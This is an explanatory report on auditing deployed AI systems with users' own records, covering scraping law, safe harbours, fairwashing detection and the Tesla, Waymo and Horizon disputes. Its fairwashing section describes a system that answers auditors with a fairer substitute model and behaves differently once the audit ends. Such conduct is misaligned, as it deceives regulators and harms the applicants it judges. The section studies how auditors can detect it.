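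AlgorithmWatch launched an extension in March 2020 that collected what volunteers saw in their Instagram feeds, and about 1,500 people installed it. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing certain kinds of bodies, and that politicians probably reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both findings. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" unless the group resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, decided it couldn't afford a court case, and closed the project on 13 July. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it hadn't threatened to sue and had tried to find a way for the work to continue.

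Facebook also argued that the project broke the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that its published code showed this. The reply is only partly convincing, because outsiders can't confirm that a server runs the published code, and under the GDPR, receiving personal data already counts as processing it. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data, so the lack of consent didn't prove a violation. Filtering out the pictures on volunteers' computers, before any data reached the server, would have been a much better defence.

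AlgorithmWatch also deleted its own copy of the data when it closed the project, while its media partners kept anonymised versions. An American group in the same position should talk to a lawyer before deleting its data, given what happened to BrandTotal.

### When does collecting data count as hacking?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". Breaking it can be a crime, and a company can also sue if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the law that would have made ordinary computer users criminals. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that the ban on unauthorised access doesn't apply to public web pages.

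The BrandTotal case is the most useful for an auditor because the firm had collected adverts in so many ways.

| How BrandTotal collected the adverts | Did it break the hacking law? |
|---|---|
| An extension copied what Facebook sent to people as they browsed | No |
| The firm's computers visited pages that were open to the public | No |
| Contractors with permission to use Facebook visited pages the firm had chosen | No |
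| An extension made people's browsers send Facebook extra requests, after Meta had withdrawn the firm's permission | Yes |
| The firm used accounts it had bought or invented to reach pages behind a login, after Meta had withdrawn its permission | Yes |

Users had agreed to the extra requests, but that didn't help BrandTotal once Meta had told it to stop. An auditor who receives a letter like Meta's should immediately turn off any feature that sends requests of its own. The $5,000 threshold offers little protection, because a company could reach it just by investigating the auditor. Meta claimed $98,784 for investigating BrandTotal, and the court refused to rule out such costs.

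The most important recent ruling concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, which has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome, and that Perplexity refused to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued and won a temporary ban in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, finding that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

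The outcome depended on technical details. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. A volunteer audit could work the same way. A service that logs in to people's accounts from its own servers would be in a weaker legal position, even with their permission.

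The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) had urged this outcome because journalists and researchers rely on similar tools. The ruling is good news for them, but it is preliminary and covers only one product, and the court left open whether a more independent assistant would be treated differently.

The ruling may also be worse for volunteers than for auditors. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments that follow McCarthy's analysis in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself isn't responsible. The judges were worried about exposing users to criminal charges, so prosecution seems unlikely. But volunteers could still lose their accounts, even if the audit is legal for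 its organisers.

### Breach of contract

Terms of service are now the bigger legal problem. Facebook's terms ban collecting data "using automated means" without permission, and Meta won its contract claim against BrandTotal without having to prove it had lost money. The ruling covered even the extension that hadn't broken the hacking law. But it's a weak precedent against similar extensions, because BrandTotal had given up the argument that this extension complied with the terms. *Can Facebook Stop Data Snarfers?* points out that the court found the terms fair partly because BrandTotal was a sophisticated business. A volunteer who had never read the terms might do better in court.

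Two later rulings favoured people who collect data. In January 2024 a judge found that the scraping company Bright Data hadn't broken Meta's terms, because it collected only public data while logged out, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data* reports. Two months later, in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc* (2024), another judge dismissed X's lawsuit against a non-profit that had scraped posts for research into hate speech. X appealed, but the judges at the hearing seemed sceptical, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the researchers could be liable for publishing true information.

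Even an auditor with a strong case has to consider the cost of a lawsuit, because winning can still be ruinously expensive. The BrandTotal ruling listed eight lawyers for BrandTotal and at least 15 for Meta. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute cite a survey of 167 researchers which found that more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit, though this wasn't the only reason, since X had also ended free access to its data that year.

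### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects researchers from lawsuits and bans if they follow certain rules. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to one for social media, since it entitles qualifying researchers to data from very large platforms. But its rules on access to public data don't clearly cover the personal feeds that AlgorithmWatch was collecting from volunteers. The Act also gives no general protection to a driver or tenant who gathers evidence.

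In the United States, the Knight First Amendment Institute has proposed that Congress protect public-interest research that preserves privacy. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI developers to commit to such protections themselves, according to FAS (2024), an American science-policy group. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which fully protected outside researchers. Some had suspended people who reported flaws.

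In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company, published a standard promise that organisations can adopt for people testing their AI systems in good faith. It should help where a company wants its system tested. Deployers that would rather avoid scrutiny are the least likely to adopt it, though audits of their systems need the protection most. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found that none included a safe harbour for security research that uses AI.

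The best objection to a broad legal safe harbour is that data brokers would call themselves researchers, as the developer in the Cambridge Analytica affair did. Restricting the safe harbour to universities would solve that problem but exclude unions, newsrooms and tenants' groups. A better law would protect anyone who meets strict conditions on consent, security and what they collect, whoever employs them.

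### Choosing a method

The ranking below is for the United States and runs from lowest to highest risk. In Europe, collecting personal data by any method also brings duties under the GDPR, including duties to people who appear in someone else's records.

| Method | Legal risk to the auditor | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots taken by hand, diaries and payslips | Lowest, since a ban on automated collection doesn't apply | Scale, and anything people forget to record |
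| Data exports that people obtain themselves | Very low | Independence from the deployer's database |
| Collecting public pages while logged out | Low after the *hiQ* and Bright Data rulings | Everything the system personalises |
| An extension that only copies what people see | Low under hacking law, moderate under contract | Phone apps, and pages that people don't visit |
| A tool that clicks or searches for the user | Uncertain, even after the Perplexity ruling | Some realism, because the tool changes what the person does |
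| Sock-puppet accounts | Highest, especially after a warning letter | Real people's experiences |

For most small groups, screenshots taken by hand are the best choice, and they were enough for the Instacart audit. But they aren't enough for following thousands of people for months, as Mozilla did on YouTube, or for giving matching accounts different histories. An auditor who needs to do either should pay for legal advice before recruiting anyone, and choose volunteers who could manage without their accounts if they lost them.

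## Comparing the records with the deployer's account, and using them in disputes

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them, so the cars did well in the laboratory. This was discovered because researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

A company could do the same with an AI system. Suppose a regulator tests a hiring system through an interface the company built for auditors. The company could connect that interface to a fairer model than the one that judges real applicants, a practice researchers call *fairwashing*. It would seem to be cooperating fully, since it would answer every question the regulator sent. To catch it, the regulator would need to know what the company had told real applicants.

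### Comparing two sources

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor with access only to the official interface can't detect this substitution. The company knows the auditor's questions and the measure of fairness, so it can look for answers that pass and return those. The auditor then accurately measures the fairness of answers that no applicant receives. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the substitute model can answer those too.

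The proposed remedy is to compare the interface with a source the company can't manipulate, such as what users see. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would differ if the company were honest.

For example, 100 applicants could give an auditor their applications and the company's decisions (interview or rejection). The auditor submits the same applications through the audit interface. Suppose errors in copying and matching the files cause 5% of the results to disagree even when nobody is cheating. If the company also alters a share *g* of its answers, the expected rate of mismatches is:

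mismatch rate = *g* × 0.95 + (1 − *g*) × 0.05

The first part covers altered answers that the auditor matched correctly, and the second covers honest answers that the auditor got wrong. An honest company would produce ten or more mismatches only about 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable threshold for raising the alarm.

| Share of answers the company alters | Expected mismatches in 100 | Chance of ten or more |
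|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 48% |
| 10% | 14 | 91% |
| 20% | 23 | Over 99% |

A hundred records would probably expose a company that altered a tenth of its answers, but about half the time they would miss a company that altered a twentieth.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method on a simulated company whose model gave women a favourable result at 24% of the rate for men. To look fair, the company had to alter about a third of the refusals to women, and 127 cross-checks detected the alterations 70% of the time. The paper's formula gives nearly 100% for those inputs. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but one possible reason is that some of the checks were on men, whose results the company never altered. The test also didn't involve a real company trying to avoid detection.

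The method assumes, among other things, that the company doesn't know which people are helping the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that a company that knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor should therefore keep the contributors' records secret until the interface has answered, and hide the contributors' applications among many others.

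The auditor also has to measure the normal error rate without the company's help. If the company persuaded the auditor that 14% of results normally disagree, the auditor would have to raise the alarm threshold from 10 mismatches to 21, and a company that altered a tenth of its answers would almost always go undetected.

Finally, a company can behave well during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions protects an auditor better than choosing them at random. Contributors can help by continuing to send in their results after the audit ends.

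### Ruling out innocent causes

Most mismatches have duller explanations than fairwashing. It makes sense to start with the ones that are cheapest to check:

1. **Definitions.** Uber's average cut looked stable or rising depending on whether people used the mean or the median.
2. **Dates and versions.** The records may come from before a software update and the company's figures from after it. Anthropic's dated list of changes, for instance, didn't line up with most of the decline in one programmer's logs.
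3. **Who is included.** The company may have left out new users, website users or people in certain countries.
4. **The auditor's own mistakes.** If there are any, the company will probably find them.
5. **Chance.** This includes random A/B tests and models that give different answers to the same question.
6. **Mistakes in the company's data.** The auditor should send the company the specific cases that still don't match and ask for the original entries.

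Concealment becomes a serious possibility if a mismatch remains after all six checks. It's more likely if the discrepancies nearly all favour the company, affect only what the auditor is measuring, or began when the company learned of the audit. None of these signs proves intent, since an honest mistake can also favour the company.

### Facebook's missing users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had given academics incomplete data on how people interacted with links on its site. It had shared the data through a research group called Social Science One. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (New York Times, 2021) reports that the data covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could detect. Researchers had been using the data for two years.

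Feinberg reports that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the problem by comparing the data with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular content. Both sources came from Facebook and should have agreed, so the comparison could reveal the problem without any users' records.

Facebook's error was probably innocent, because it made the company look worse. In an addendum to an earlier paper, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) found that fake news received 10% of clicks in the flawed data and 7% in the corrected data.

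Independent records had already contained a clue to the error in Facebook's data. In their original paper, the researchers had compared that data with browsing records from a Nielsen panel. Facebook's data included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, so the researchers limited the panel's records to the same links. The panel's figure was 7%, and Facebook's was 10%. A difference in the devices covered was a reasonable explanation for the gap, but it proved wrong when Facebook corrected its data and the gap disappeared.

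The 100-share rule, which Facebook had disclosed, distorted the results more than the mistake did. Without that rule, the panel's figure for fake news was 2.5% of clicks. Anyone who overlooked the rule would therefore have got a figure nearly three times too high, even from the corrected data.

### Tesla's crash data

The most important evidence in the Key Largo case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, was Tesla's own telemetry, which the plaintiffs' side recovered from the car's computer. The case is often wrongly described as one in which outsiders' evidence outweighed the company's.

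The recovered data confirmed that Tesla had received the collision snapshot and showed what the car had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui describe a video made from the data, in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through the parked truck. The driver was going about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). At that speed, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds.

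The data didn't establish who was to blame. A warning 1.3 seconds before impact might have come too late for a driver who was looking for a dropped phone, but Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the award against it was $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia were asking an appeals court to overturn or reduce the award, according to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site.

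Tesla's failure to produce the data may have mattered as much as what the data showed. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", but Tesla called it irrelevant.

### School-bus cameras and Waymo

The records in the dispute over Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, were much more independent. The Austin school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025 that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five of these incidents, including one in which a student was still in the road, happened after Waymo had assured the district in a letter of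 5 November that software updates were in place.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) counts only 12 citations, but both totals can be right. The district counted every pass it knew of, while Waymo counted only the citations it had traced to one fault, in which the driving system classed its own car as being in the way while stopping for a bus, and drove on. The citations Waymo counted also ended on 14 November, six days before the district's letter.

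The five later passes don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Some of the five cars may still have had the old software.

Passes after 17 November are better evidence, and the cameras recorded some. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's total had reached 23 by late January and that its spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined a pass that took place on 12 January. Its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe how the Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on, then drove past after the worker answered "No".

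The bus cameras could record the car driving past but not the worker's answer. The video therefore proves that Waymo's cars were still passing buses after the recall, but it doesn't show that the fault described in the recall report was still there. Only Waymo's own records of the encounter could explain the cause. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. The district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News, so Waymo's 1.5 a week was less than 1% of the total. This doesn't show whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, because each group's total depends on how many times it came across a stopped bus. Waymo could publish that number for its own cars.

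On 24 November, Topka (2025), an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cited the 19 incidents in the district's records in an email asking Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts but announced a recall on 5 December. Waymo says its monitoring caught the first incident in September and its engineers found the cause in October. If so, the district didn't discover the fault, but its cameras let outsiders check whether Waymo's cars had stopped passing school buses illegally.

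In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That's somewhat reassuring, but schools close for the summer, and a pass leads to a citation only if someone records it.

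### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal, which didn't involve AI, shows the danger of trusting a deployer's logs. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that later belonged to Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the branch's sub-postmaster responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

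In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. One witness, Angela Burke, had paid a customer £150 during a system failure in 2016. Horizon lost the withdrawal, so the branch appeared to be £150 short. Burke had the receipt and tracked down the customer, whose bank confirmed that the money had left the account.

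This proved that Horizon was wrong about one transaction. To show that such errors could affect many branches, the claimants needed Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

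### Should courts presume that computers work?

From the mid-1980s, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. To challenge this presumption, sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's error log, but they struggled to justify asking for it without evidence of an error.

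The old rule wasted time because it required proof that every routine machine was reliable. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases, and suggested that any new rule should exclude evidence such as text messages and digital photographs. A good compromise would be to require an organisation that relies on its own system to disclose known faults, recent changes and staff access before it could benefit from the presumption. That would have helped the sub-postmasters without requiring expert evidence for routine records such as till receipts.

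### Getting personal records into court

In American federal courts, someone who offers a record has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim it is. A renter can usually meet this fairly low standard by testifying that they filmed the car at the return desk that afternoon. A qualified person can also compare the hashes of a digital copy and the original, and certify that the two match. In English civil cases, a party normally accepts that a document the other side has disclosed is genuine unless it gives notice that it wants proof.

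Getting a record admitted doesn't mean anyone will believe it. The checks for forgery and error still matter, because the other side can raise the same doubts in front of the jury.

Diaries are harder to use in court, because American courts treat a written statement as hearsay if someone offers it as proof of what it says. The diarist will usually have to testify, and can look at the diary to refresh their memory. If they still can't remember, the jury may hear the entry itself, provided the diarist wrote it while the events were fresh. An entry from the same day is therefore much more useful than one reconstructed a month later.

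### When the employer kept no records

American wage law is unusually generous to workers whose employer kept poor records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that these workers must first prove that they did work for which they weren't properly paid. They can then estimate how much, as long as the estimate is a reasonable inference from the evidence. The employer must respond with precise records or show that the estimate is unreasonable. If it can do neither, the court can award damages even though the amount is only approximate.

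Suppose a warehouse app starts employees' paid time when it assigns their first task and keeps no record of how long they waited for it. Twenty employees' diaries show an average wait of 25 minutes per shift. If the waiting counts as work, the employer can't defeat a claim for unpaid wages just by arguing that the diaries are inexact.

A sample can sometimes support a claim for a much larger group. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), meat-plant workers sought pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson hadn't recorded. An expert estimated the average times from 744 videotaped observations, and the Supreme Court allowed the workers to rely on these estimates. The jury awarded about $2.9 million, less than half what the expert's figures implied.

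The rule makes it easier for people to prove how much work they did, but they still have to prove that they did some. It applies only to employees' wage claims, so it wouldn't help a renter wrongly billed for damage, or drivers whom the law treats as independent contractors.

### Inquiry, disclosure and proof

A record too weak to win a case can still start an inquiry. According to Michigan Public (2025), NHTSA opened its October 2025 inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in response to one media report. In its opening notice, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The table shows what the Austin clips could be used for at each stage in the United States.

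| Aim | What someone has to show | What the clips could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Enough to convince a regulator that a problem is worth investigating | Easily meet the standard |
| Obtain telemetry in a civil case | A plausible legal claim, and data that is relevant and proportionate to it | Identify the encounters whose logs to request |
| Win a civil case | Usually, that the claim is more likely true than not | Prove that cars passed buses, but not why |
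| Convict someone of a crime | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Prove the passes, but not who was to blame |

A contributor's record can supply the time and place needed to request specific logs, such as those from one car between 7:50 and 8:00 on a particular morning. Such a request is much harder to refuse than one for all of a company's telemetry, which will probably fail as disproportionate.

Anyone who expects a dispute should write to the deployer immediately, list the data they need and ask it to stop any automatic deletion. If electronic evidence still disappears, American federal courts can tell a jury to assume that it was unfavourable to the company, but generally only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. In the Tesla case, the judge didn't find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. They could recover it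 only because the police still had the computer and someone could read it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that extracting the same data after a crash today would be impossible.
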